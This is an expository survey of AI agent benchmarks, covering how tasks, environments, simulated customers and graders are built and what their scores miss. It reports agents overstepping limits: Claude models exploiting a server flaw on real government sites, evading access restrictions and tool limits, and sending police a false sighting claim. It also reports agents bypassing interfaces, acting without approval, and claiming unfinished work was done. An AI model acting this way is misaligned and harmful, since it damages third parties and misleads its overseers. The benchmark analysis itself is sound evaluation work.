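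GAIA has a milder form of the same problem. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions are unnaturally detailed in order to rule out other answers. A real user would ask a vaguer question, and a good assistant would cite its sources or choose the most trustworthy one.

### Rules for question writers

The makers of these benchmarks give their writers similar rules, each of which prevents a particular failure.

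| Rule | Usual check | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| There is one short answer | A reviewer looks for others that fit | Correct answers lose points |
| The answer is stable over time | The writer specifies a date or page version | The key becomes outdated |
| One search isn't enough | The writer tries the obvious searches | The test measures simple lookup |
| Models don't already know it | Models try the question offline | The test measures memory |
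| Agents can reach the evidence | The writer checks for paywalls, logins and bans on bots | Agents that respect the rules can't succeed |
| Other people confirm the answer | Independent solvers or reviewers | The writer's mistakes survive |

The astronaut question illustrates the first two rules. Without the instruction to leave out people who never flew, "See; 0" would be a reasonable answer. The date in August 2023 determines which flights count. Some facts are too unstable even for a dated question, and LiveBrowseComp excludes box-office totals and league standings that are still changing. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), which generates questions automatically, outdated or incorrect source data caused 35% of the errors that human reviewers found, and ambiguous descriptions caused another 28%.

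Checking for memorised answers requires some judgement, because a model may guess right. Aji and colleagues gave 500 candidate questions to seven models without internet access, and 121 of the questions got a correct answer from at least one model. They removed the questions that two or more models got right, and those that only one model got right if a lucky guess seemed unlikely. This eliminated 77 questions and left 44 that a single model had got right.

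Having people solve each question independently takes more work than any other check. For GAIA, two new people answered each of 623 draft questions. Only 68% of the drafts were valid as written, and only 47% at Level 3. The researchers repaired or discarded the rest. They estimate that each question took two hours of work including validation, or more than 900 hours for the whole set. Some faults probably remained. *OWL* (2025), a paper on a multi-agent system, attributes 9.62% of that system's failures on GAIA to ambiguous language or questions.

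This check doesn't work for BrowseComp-style questions, because two independent solvers who each have a 30% chance of success will both find the answer only 9% of the time. Reviewers for LiveBrowseComp instead follow the writer's evidence page by page. They also have several language models suggest other answers, and test each one against all the conditions. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) discards a question if more than 80% of the solutions give the same answer and it differs from the key, assuming that this answer is also valid. That rule could also remove good questions on which models share a misconception. Even with these checks, the harder a question is to search for, the less certain its makers can be that the key is the only right answer.

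### What a correct answer leaves out

Short answers are cheap to grade, and when a program matches them to the answer key, everyone who runs it gets the same result. Running the agents can still be expensive. On the *GAIA Benchmark* page of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), one pass through 165 public questions with 2025 models cost between $5 and $1,686.

Single answers also make it easy to test whether an agent is consistent across repeated runs and whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. An agent can be predictable even if most of its answers are wrong. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page on reliability lists nearly equal reliability scores, 0.82 and 0.84, for two agents whose accuracy on GAIA was 25.7% and 79.2%.

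A bigger weakness is that an agent may reach the right answer by a bad method. GAIA doesn't grade the method, because many methods are legitimate. Even at launch, GPT-4 answered some questions meant to require a web browser because it had memorised the facts. *LiveBrowseComp* found that MiniMax M2.5, with no tools, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four attempts. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers have also leaked onto the public web.

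LiveBrowseComp is designed to separate searching from remembering, with 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the eleven models scored 14 to 36 percentage points lower than on BrowseComp, while people did about equally well on both (31% and 30%). This is good evidence that BrowseComp scores overstate how well agents find information they don't already know. That may not matter to a user who only wants the answer, but it matters to a company that needs an agent to research last week's events.

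In another experiment, six models searched a document collection from which the researchers had removed all the supporting evidence. Average success fell to 6.2%, from 26.1% when the models answered from memory. The researchers consider this a failure because they think a robust agent would have kept its plausible first answer. But an agent that declines to give an answer it can't support may be doing what its user wants, and a grader that checks only the final answer can't give it credit for that.

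Short answers also can't show whether an agent acts well. GAIA doesn't require agents to upload files, post comments or book meetings, partly to avoid spamming real websites. The invoice task could become the GAIA-style question "How many extra chairs did the furniture firm bill for?" An agent that answers "2" has probably compared the invoice with the order, though it could have guessed. It might also have paid the invoice or overwritten February's rows.

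## Building web and desktop environments

To test what an agent does as well as what it reports, benchmark makers build an environment, let the agent work in it, and then inspect what it changed. The environment has to start every run in the same state, accept the actions a person could take, and let a checking program read its files, databases and program settings.

Grading the final state lets the agent choose how to complete the task. Some earlier benchmarks compared an agent's clicks with a recorded demonstration, so an agent that found a page through the search box could lose points if the demonstrator had used the menu. A state check on the invoice task reads the payments sheet and the outbox, and gives the same result whether the agent typed each amount or pasted it.

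### WebArena's copies of websites

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built four websites that testers run on their own machines: an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and the back office of a shop. They chose these after sorting about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. The sites run on open-source software that many real sites use, and they contain data sampled from real sites. Agents can also use a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of Wikipedia. Each site comes in a container, which packages everything the site needs to run, and a script resets it to the same starting state.

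The researchers made the benchmark's 812 tasks by filling in 241 templates. Tasks from the same template can differ a lot in difficulty. For example, copying one named code project to the user's account takes a few clicks, while copying every project Facebook has published takes many.

When a task asks for information, the grader compares the agent's answer with a key. When a task changes a site, the grader retrieves the relevant content through a database query, an API request or a short script run on the page, and then checks it. One task tells the agent to post a question about whether the user needs a car in New York. The grader finds the newest post and checks that its address belongs to the "nyc" forum and that its text contains "a car in NYC". This check would pass a post that surrounded the phrase with nonsense and fail one that asked about "a car in New York City".

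When the benchmark launched in July 2023, the best agent, based on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a 170-task sample, averaging 110 seconds per task. About half of the students' failures came from misreading the request or leaving something out.

A few WebArena tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish, and the agent should say so. When the instructions told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it recognised 78% of the impossible tasks but also gave up on 55% of the possible ones, and scored 11.70% overall. Removing only that instruction raised its score to 14.41%. The published rates imply that about 4% of tasks are impossible, so an agent that gave up on every task would have scored about 4%, close to the weakest tested model's 5%.

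### What the agent sees and may do

An environment can present a page as an image or as text. A screenshot shows what a person would see, but the agent has to work out the pixel position of each click. An accessibility tree lists the buttons, links and text fields on the page with their labels. WebArena numbers these elements, so an agent can press "Add to Cart" by choosing element 1582.

The accessibility tree lets models that can't process images take the test, but it removes part of what makes computer use hard. It also helps little with retouching a photograph, which has no labelled parts. The agents tested at WebArena's launch worked from accessibility trees. OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, offers screenshots, trees or both, and Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the tree helped some models and misled others.

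Benchmark makers also decide which actions to allow. WebArena agents can click, type, scroll, press keys, switch tabs and go to an address. Xie and colleagues point out that such a list leaves out right-clicking and holding down a key while selecting several items. OSWorld accepts any mouse or keyboard action, written as a short line of Python code, along with three special commands: wait, declare the task done, or declare it impossible.

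A desktop also has a terminal, so an agent limited to mouse and keyboard can still open a command line and do most of its work there. Some harnesses make this easier, such as *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which lets its agent send commands directly to the test machine as well as click. The project also used a different model as judge and simulated user than the benchmark's launch tests did, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the launch results.

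### One OSWorld task, from starting state to checking script

OSWorld has 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system, set in applications such as a web browser, an email program, office software and an image editor. Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the agent can damage without harming the real one. In one task, the agent must delete Amazon's tracking data from the browser.

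1. The environment creates a virtual machine from a saved snapshot. A configuration file then prepares the task by downloading files, opening programs and arranging windows. Storing a separate snapshot for each task would take gigabytes apiece. For this task, Chrome must already contain cookies from Amazon, the small records that let a site recognise a visitor. Otherwise the check would pass before the agent did anything.
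2. The agent looks at the screen and acts. It might open Chrome's settings, search the stored site data for Amazon, delete the entries and declare the task done. The launch tests allowed 15 steps.
3. The environment does any tidying that the check needs. In other tasks, this includes saving a file or reopening a program.
4. A retrieval function copies the cookie data out of the virtual machine.
5. The checking function looks for cookies from Amazon. If it finds none, the agent scores 1, and otherwise 0.

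A check that only confirms Amazon's cookies are gone also passes an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser and logged the user out of every site. The task author can catch this only by thinking of it in advance and checking that the other cookies are still there.

Desktop checks are laborious to write because programs store their data in different ways. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 checking functions, and some of the work involved decrypting account information from the email program. If the right answer changes over time, as a researcher's citation count does, the grader fetches the current value from the web when it scores the attempt.

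In April 2024, the best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks, compared with 72.36% for people. On tasks that involved several applications, no agent completed more than 6.57%. Agents often misjudged where to click, repeated actions, or failed to handle unexpected windows. By June 2026, the best agents completed about 80% of the tasks, though the tasks are short, typically taking a person about two minutes.

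### OSWorld 2.0: longer work that changes along the way

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) introduced 108 longer workflows. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, based on annotators' estimates, which were given in ranges as wide as two to five hours. Claude Opus 4.7, making one tool call at a time, averaged 318 calls per task.

In one task, the user wants to claim the costs of attending a conference where they gave a talk. The agent has to find account codes in a policy document, receipts in an inbox and matching charges in a bank account. One receipt lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total, and only the total matches the bank charge. The form also requires an employee number, which appears only in a claim the user submitted earlier. The instruction mentions the earlier claim, but the agent has to open it to find the number. The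 number is an example of hidden state, which is information the task requires but the instruction doesn't give. In the published example, the agent took 493 steps and scored 0.76. It submitted the claim, but with an error in the daily allowance and some evidence missing from the attachments.

Other tasks change while the agent is working. In one, an accountant asks the agent to fill in a purchase-order form according to rules that a manager has posted in a chat channel. While the agent is reading requests, the manager makes an exception for one camera. Later the manager raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that read the channel only at the start would follow the old rules and fail. Ten of the 108 tasks change this way. In six others the agent needs to ask the user something, and a language model with a fixed set of facts plays the user.

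Yuan and colleagues built 31 websites, including imitations of Gmail, Slack and a bank, so that they could control what arrives and when. They gave most of the sites new names, partly so that an agent wouldn't end up on the real Gmail. Each site keeps its data in a structured text file. The set-up program writes the starting version, the agent changes it by using the site, and the grader reads the final version along with any files the agent uploaded. Each run has its own copy of the data, so many agents can use the same site at once without interfering with each other.

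The grader checks the final state against an average of 27 weighted checkpoints per task. Programs score about 88% of the available credit. Language models score the rest by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email is appropriate. The model used as judge agreed with human graders on 98.5% of the checkpoints in a 20-task sample.

Two people also completed each task to check that it was solvable, and the researchers ran agents on it to look for loopholes. For example, a task asking for the shortest walking route needs a check that the route isn't for driving. Some errors remained. In a visa task, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that a bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000, asked the user for a new one and submitted the application. It still lost credit because of a fault in the grader. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) is about such errors.

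The launch tests allowed up to 500 steps, with screenshots as the only view of the computer.

| Model, June 2026 | Complete success | Partial credit | Average credit on unfinished tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (several actions per step) | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (several actions per step) | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 (several actions per step) | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% | $26 |
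| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (one action per step) | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 (one action per step) | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% | $2 |

Yuan and colleagues describe the remaining difficulty as a "last mile" between partial progress and finished work. The average scores on unfinished tasks, calculated from the two score columns, suggest a larger gap. Opus 4.8 earned less than half of the credit on average for tasks it didn't finish. Some of those attempts surely came close to finishing, but most can't have. Its total cost comes to about $350 per finished task, compared with about $200 for GPT-5.5.

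Success also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes and none of the 17 that take more than 163 minutes. Three other models also scored zero on those 17. Seventeen tasks are too few to establish a hard limit, since a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all of them about one time in six. Many short tasks were hard too. Agents averaged less than 30% of the credit on 44% of the tasks that take people under half an hour.

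### Why agents failed

According to Yuan and colleagues, agents failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it, and seldom because they couldn't click or write code. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval that arrived late. Recovering from mistakes and repairing them made up less than 7% of each agent's activity, which fits the low recovery rates Hu and colleagues found on other desktop tasks.

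The researchers conclude that agents are weakest when they have to find hidden state or keep up with changes. The raw scores don't show this clearly. Opus 4.7 earned 50.4% partial credit on tasks with hidden state, slightly above its overall average, and completed three of the ten tasks that change midway. It did worse on tasks that involve editing images or video, or following a tutorial. But most tasks combine several difficulties, so a low score doesn't show which one caused the failure. The researchers therefore rely mainly on transcripts, checking whether an agent reached a particular difficulty and failed because of it. The transcripts are better evidence about causes than the raw scores, but the analysis depends on the labellers' judgement and on one run per model.

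The transcripts also show successes that didn't test what the task was meant to test. In a hotel-booking task, a pop-up keeps moving, so its close button is somewhere else by the time an agent clicks. GPT-5.5 got past it by reading the website's code, finding the internal command that opens the checkout page and sending it directly. It received full marks because the final state was correct. In a task built around a browser game, GPT-5.5 wrote a script that played the game.

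Grading by final state can't distinguish these methods from ordinary use of the site unless the makers add separate checks. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in 27 of the 108 tasks and Opus 4.7 in 45, counting actions such as forcing programs to close and changing system settings. They also wrote eight safety checks, which they report separately from the score. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received full marks for publishing a software project that still contained a secret key the researchers had planted.

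### Live websites or copies

Copying websites takes a lot of work, and even OSWorld 2.0 has only 31 copied sites. Benchmarks based on real sites can cover far more. Multimodal-Mind2Web, for example, draws its tasks from 137 sites. Real sites also have advertisements, odd layouts and slow pages that a copy may leave out. An agent that does well on a copy may have learned the copy's quirks, a risk that Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

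Live sites make fair comparisons difficult because their layouts and stock change, and some block automated visitors. *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (2025) describes skipping Multimodal-Mind2Web tasks when their websites are unavailable. If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks and ten of its failures involve sites that later go offline, skipping those ten raises its score to 67% without any change in the agent. Testers also can't query a real shop's database to check whether an order exists. In the same study, a vision model judges success from screenshots, which may not show everything the agent changed.

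Live testing can also affect people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on real sites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases found so far minimal.

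*Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that in one case, which involved a homicide, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a message claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

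Telling agents to read real websites but not submit anything would have only partly addressed this, because Claude also broke through restrictions while trying to read data. GPT-5.5 behaved similarly when it used the hotel site's internal commands, but that harmed nobody because the site was a copy. Tasks that involve sending, buying or deleting are therefore better run on a copy, where the grader can also read the database. Questions about current events still need the live web or a saved collection of pages. OSWorld 2.0 copies the sites that hold task data and leaves the rest of the web open for searching. This keeps the important records under control, but an agent can still act on a real site it finds while searching.

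Copies also need version control, because correcting a task or a website can change scores. Yuan and colleagues give every release a fixed set of tasks, sites, code and machine images, and they advise against comparing results across releases. Their launch results are for the release of 24 June 2026.

### AGIBenchmark: the same task with and without a change

The purchase-order task differs from other OSWorld 2.0 tasks in many ways, so a low score on it doesn't show how much the manager's messages mattered. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving agents the same task under different conditions. It has 24 invented tasks, including rebooking a train journey, matching invoices to purchase orders and repairing software. Agents use purpose-built tools, such as a booking command, and see no screens.

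In the ordinary condition, the agent has the final information from the start. In the correction condition, one piece of information is out of date, and the agent receives an explicit correction when it first uses that information. The correct final state is the same in both. Fifteen open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, attempted each task once in both conditions. In the ordinary condition, the two best models completed 22 of the 24 tasks and three models completed none.

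Across the 360 pairs of runs, the correction turned 52 successes into failures and 20 failures into successes, lowering the success rate by about nine percentage points. Some of these switches must be luck, but luck alone should produce about as many in each direction. The test is easier than OSWorld 2.0 in one respect, because the agent is told about the correction and doesn't have to notice it in a chat channel.

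In another condition, which applies to the 12 tasks that require the agent to change something, the system gives an unclear reply to the agent's first attempt. The change has gone through in one version of the task but not in the other. For example, if an agent posts an invoice and can't tell from the reply whether the posting worked, it should check the ledger, because posting again might pay the supplier twice and doing nothing might leave the supplier unpaid.

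Agents completed 67 of 180 runs when the change had gone through, almost as many as the 70 they completed with clear replies. When it hadn't gone through, they completed only 14. Agents that take an unclear reply as success would produce this pattern, and the logs support that explanation. In 235 of the 310 runs in which an agent received the unclear reply, it neither successfully checked the result nor successfully retried. Zhu and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the data, and it covers only 12 small tasks and no proprietary models, so the exact rates may not hold for the strongest agents. The design would work for those agents too. A benchmark that ran only the version in which the change went through would have missed the problem almost entirely.

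## Simulating customers, businesses and games

Customers, colleagues and markets respond to what an agent does, whereas the copied websites in OSWorld 2.0 mostly stay the same until the agent changes them. Benchmark makers imitate these responses with a language model that plays a person, code that simulates a business, or a game. Such environments can test whether an agent follows company rules when a customer wants something else, or learns from the results of its decisions. They also add a source of error, because a simulated customer may behave in ways its designers didn't intend.

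### A customer, a policy and a database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in customer service. The agent has a written policy, tools for reading and changing a company's database, and a chat with a customer. GPT-4 plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks, with a database of 1,000 orders, and 50 airline tasks, with a database of 2,000 reservations.

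In one retail task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy forbids doing both because it allows only one return or exchange per delivered order.

1. Davis gives a name and postcode, and the agent uses them to find the account and the order.
2. Davis makes both requests together. The agent has to explain that only one is possible.
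3. The private instruction tells Davis to choose whichever saves more money, and to ask for both amounts. The agent works out that the return is worth $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
4. Davis confirms the return and the agent files it, which changes the order's status to "return requested". The exchange tool works only on orders marked "delivered", so the agent can't add the exchange afterwards.

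The grader compares the final database with the correct one, in which the return is the only change. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". An attempt succeeds only if it passes both checks. The wording of the conversation doesn't otherwise matter, which is useful because the customer phrases things differently in every run.

This comparison works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If the instruction left out the payment method, the customer might name a different card each time, and the final databases would differ. Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks it rarely or never completed for ambiguities.

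Agents can still pass while breaking some rules. An agent would get full marks even if it violated the policy by filing the return before Davis confirmed it. In the airline tasks, customers sometimes ask for things the agent should refuse, such as changing a basic economy flight, though the agent may be able to offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. When the correct response is to refuse and change nothing, an agent that does nothing also leaves the database correct.

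At launch in June 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks, with at most 30 actions per attempt. Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all k attempts. For GPT-4o on retail tasks, this was below 25% over eight attempts.

The researchers also removed the policy from the agent's prompt. GPT-4o's retail score fell by only 4.4 percentage points, so most of its retail successes needed little more than common sense about shopping. Its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, since an agent can't use common sense to work out how many bags an airline allows each class of member. The airline tasks are therefore the better test of rule-following, although there are fewer than half as many of them.

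### When the simulated customer is wrong

Yao and colleagues read 40 failed GPT-4o attempts at retail tasks and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction. Those faults were easy to fix, but mistakes the customer makes during the conversation are harder to prevent. In one attempt, a customer who wanted a less bright lamp accepted the agent's suggestion without checking whether it fitted. In another, a customer who wanted to exchange two items agreed to exchange one first, not knowing the agent could make only one exchange per order.

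Yao and colleagues argue that real customers make such mistakes too, and that agents should be able to handle them. This is a fair defence in both cases, since the agent had the policy and the product data and the customer didn't. It doesn't hold if the model playing the customer departs from its instruction. Suppose Davis's private instruction is to request a refund to a credit card, but the simulated Davis asks for a gift card. An agent that follows the request leaves the database in the wrong state and loses the point.

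*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), a workplace benchmark, cites two studies in which changing only the simulator changed agents' scores. Reports of tau-bench results should therefore name the model that played the customer as well as the agent's model and harness. CoworkerBench also checks every run after it ends and discards it if a scripted event didn't happen as written. This check can't catch everything, because the simulated colleagues write all their own replies.

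Later versions of tau-bench give the customer more to do. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools. This resembles technical support, where the agent can't fix a phone directly and has to talk its owner through the steps. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds customers with emotions and extends the format to ten domains. Its tasks need 6.5 tool calls on average, compared with 3.0 in tau-bench and 3.2 in τ²-bench. Simulating an angry customer makes the test more like real service work, but the simulator can also portray the anger inaccurately.

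### Simulated companies

An employee deals with several people at once and often has to find out what needs doing. *TheAgentCompany* simulates a small software firm where the agent browses internal websites, writes code, runs programs and messages coworkers. In the published tests, the best agent completed 30% of the tasks.

*WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that each of these tasks creates or resets its own environment, so nothing the agent does in one task affects the next. The firm also contains only the systems and data that the tasks need. A real company has years of old decisions, and its employees see different parts of them. An agent in the simulated firm has less chance to follow an outdated memo or to assume that a colleague has read a file the colleague can't open.

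*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), published on 2 December 2026, extends the simulation to a nine-hour workday. The benchmark has 56 simulated company environments, each with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 colleagues. The handbook runs to 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The agent handles routine duties alongside a project that spans several departments. Only colleagues can complete the project's subtasks, so the agent has to ask for work early enough and follow up, while keeping its other duties going as new events arrive.

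Programs check the business results, the timing and whether the agent did anything prohibited. The agent gets credit for a workday only if it meets every responsibility and takes no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%). Of the 18 models tested, 13 solved fewer than 20%.

This rule magnifies small differences in reliability, as long chains of steps do, so the weaker agents may be handling most of the work correctly. If a day had 20 independent requirements, an agent that met each one 92.3% of the time would solve only 20% of days. The strict rule still makes sense if nobody will check the agent's work, since a company can't tell in advance which responsibility the agent will miss.

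Handling many tasks at once is itself difficult for agents. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* describes tests that combine up to 46 office tasks in one six-hour session. The completion rate fell from 16.7% with 12 concurrent tasks to 8.7% with 46.

According to Barres and colleagues, the simulated coworkers in ORGWorld speak lines written by its makers, whereas those in CoworkerBench are language models with their own goals. Fixed lines make every run comparable and can't contradict the task, but they don't let a coworker bargain, change the subject or press for information that the agent should keep private. CoworkerBench's coworkers can do all of this, but they act only when the agent or the script gives them a turn. Each of the agent's turns takes 30 simulated seconds, so a slow model has as much time as a fast one.

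### How agents fail among colleagues

CoworkerBench's 100 tasks are technically easy. In one, the agent is a television programming director, and a network broadcast has displaced a local show. The agent has to update the listings, tell the right departments, and deal with an advertiser who had bought time during the show. It must not offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra passed once in three attempts. In the other two, it made the offer without approval, and in one of those it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had read it.

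This pattern was common across the eleven models. On average, they passed 92.8% of the checks that were hard for technical reasons, 69.7% of those that were hard because of other people, and 61.3% of those that called for discretion or fairness. Astra, the best model, solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 50.0% in all three. When the researchers let models reason for longer, failures to do something required fell by 30%, but failures to hold back fell by only 10%.

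Barres and colleagues also had 54 professionals do the same workdays. The average agent did better than the professionals on everything except discretion, where the two were about equal. So keeping confidences and waiting for approval are hard for people too, at least in these tasks. The absolute scores are less informative, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, and an ordinary office day would contain many easier ones.

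*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) places an agent in a simulated engineering firm, where it receives a short handoff note and has to collect the rest of the requirements from 26 colleagues and the firm's records. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, agents often didn't ask again.

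Missing information was only part of the problem. When Xuan gave two models the full requirements at the start, their test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments. Agents failed the tests for 31% of the requirements they reported as done. Like the desktop agents in OSWorld 2.0, these agents needed to keep track of what was unfinished and check their work before reporting it done.

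### Profit as a score

Benchmarks that simulate a business can score agents without an answer key. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), the agent runs a vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices, and its score is the money it makes. Each step is simple, but the benchmark is meant to test whether the agent stays coherent over a long run. Performance often got worse as the run went on.

A score in money combines hundreds of decisions into one number without anyone having to say which were right. It also has no obvious maximum, so the benchmark may take longer to saturate. But a profit means little without something to compare it with. *AutoVend* (2026) gives an agent 20 machines in places such as factories and campuses, with a shared warehouse and a charge for every restocking visit. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a program that followed fixed stock-control rules.

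Profit also depends on how much risk an agent takes. Suppose two agents each start with $500 and run the business five times. The cautious one ends every run with $1,500. The bold one ends one run with $9,000 and the other four with nothing. The bold agent has the higher average, $1,800, but its median, or middle result, is zero, while the cautious agent's is $1,500. A developer who wants to know what a model can achieve might prefer the average, but an owner with one machine should look at the individual runs.

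A similar problem is that profit scores can reward dishonesty. If ten customers a month ask for a $3 refund, an agent that promises the refunds and never pays them makes $360 a year more than one that pays. It will therefore score higher unless the simulated customers stop buying. An agent that refuses to invent a rival quote when bargaining with a supplier will also look less capable than one that lies. A profit ranking therefore mixes business skill with willingness to break rules that the simulation doesn't enforce. Benchmark makers could separate the two by listing prohibited actions, as ORGWorld does, and reporting violations alongside profit.

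### Games with rules to discover

Customer service and shopkeeping are familiar from a model's training data, but benchmark makers can use games to test how an agent copes with something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of small turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has to work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning by trying actions and seeing what changes. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways.

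*Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games with 183 levels, and two further sets of 55 games each that the organisers don't release for general use. Its formula for the score compares the agent's number of actions with that of people playing for the first time. For each completed level, the credit is

credit = (human actions ÷ agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels, each of which people finish in 20 actions, and an agent completes the first level in 20 actions and the next two in 40 each, then gets stuck. It earns 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 = 2.25 points out of 15, or 15%. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 6/15, or 40%, in this example, so playing quickly can't make up for unfinished levels.

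*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) justifies counting actions by treating efficiency as a basic part of intelligence. An agent that tries every possible move may eventually win without understanding the game, and the formula gives it a low score. A low score can therefore mean either that an agent couldn't solve a game or that it used many actions to solve it, and the second matters less for work in which extra clicks do little harm. Scores also depend on the set-up. *DiG-bench* (2026) cites a July 2026 post in which OpenAI says it tripled its ARC-AGI-3 scores by enabling two settings.

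### SpireClimb and the test of a new sequel

Epoch AI's SpireClimb uses the commercial game *Slay the Spire*, in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting through a tower. The agent plays through the screen, so it needs to click accurately as well as plan. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that only months earlier the leading models could barely beat the game. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the best models won more than 90% of runs at the base difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and Astra 17%, while the other models won almost none.

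The game is nearly a decade old, and models' training data includes a great deal about it. To find out how much this helped, the researchers also tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026.

| Win rate at the hardest difficulty | *Slay the Spire* | *Slay the Spire 2* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
| Top human players (estimates) | 85% | about 95% |

Astra did better on the sequel, which it knew less about, but the sequel's hardest setting is also easier. Top players' results give a rough way to allow for that. They win 5.7 runs per loss in the original and 19 in the sequel, which is 3.4 times as many. If Astra's wins per loss had risen by the same factor, it would have won about 41% of its runs in the sequel. It won 35%, which is consistent with a small advantage from knowing the original. The evidence for that advantage is weak, because the expected figure drops to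 36% if top players really win 94% of sequel runs rather than 95%. Either way, Mantell and Stewart's conclusion that the scores don't come only from prior knowledge looks right.

A program can win the game often without being a general agent. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes one that won 90 of 100 runs at the top difficulty with one of the game's characters. It learned from 13.8 million practice games over about a month on a desktop computer, and it can't do anything else. SpireClimb is an interesting test of general agents because the language models reach their scores without such training.

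Another Epoch AI benchmark, EBR-bench, has models play a board game ten times to measure how much they learn with practice, which neither game score shows directly. According to Ou in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over the ten games. Comparing an agent's early and late attempts at the same game partly removes the effect of what it knew beforehand, which a single win rate can't do.

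### What the simulations leave out

| Simulation | What reacts to the agent | What real work adds |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | One customer | Requests with several acceptable outcomes |
| Company | Colleagues and new events | Shared history, and consequences after the day ends |
| Business | Buyers and suppliers | Physical work, laws and reputation |
| Game | Fixed rules | People who disagree about what counts as success |

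Some of these omissions make the scores reliable. Tau-bench can compare databases only because it excludes every request with two reasonable answers, even though real service desks get many of them. A game has a clear winner because it also leaves out ambiguous cases. Adding people with their own aims, as CoworkerBench does, brings the test closer to office work but requires a language model to judge the results and a procedure for discarding faulty runs.

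Longer simulations could reduce other omissions. A vending business could lose the customers who never got their refunds, and a simulated company could continue into the next day with the previous day's promises still in everyone's inbox. The advertiser who received an unauthorised offer would then expect the airtime, and the agent would have to deal with the sales manager.

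## Testing agents on professional work

The companies in ORGWorld and CoworkerBench are invented. A benchmark can instead start from work that somebody has paid for, and test whether an agent does it as well as a professional. The makers of such a benchmark have four things to decide.

1. They choose which occupations or kinds of project to cover, usually from labour statistics or the categories on a freelance website.
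2. They collect assignments, along with the files a worker would need. They can buy finished projects or ask professionals to write tasks based on their own jobs.
3. They obtain something to grade against. This can be a reference deliverable, which is the finished product a professional made for the same assignment, or it can be a rubric.
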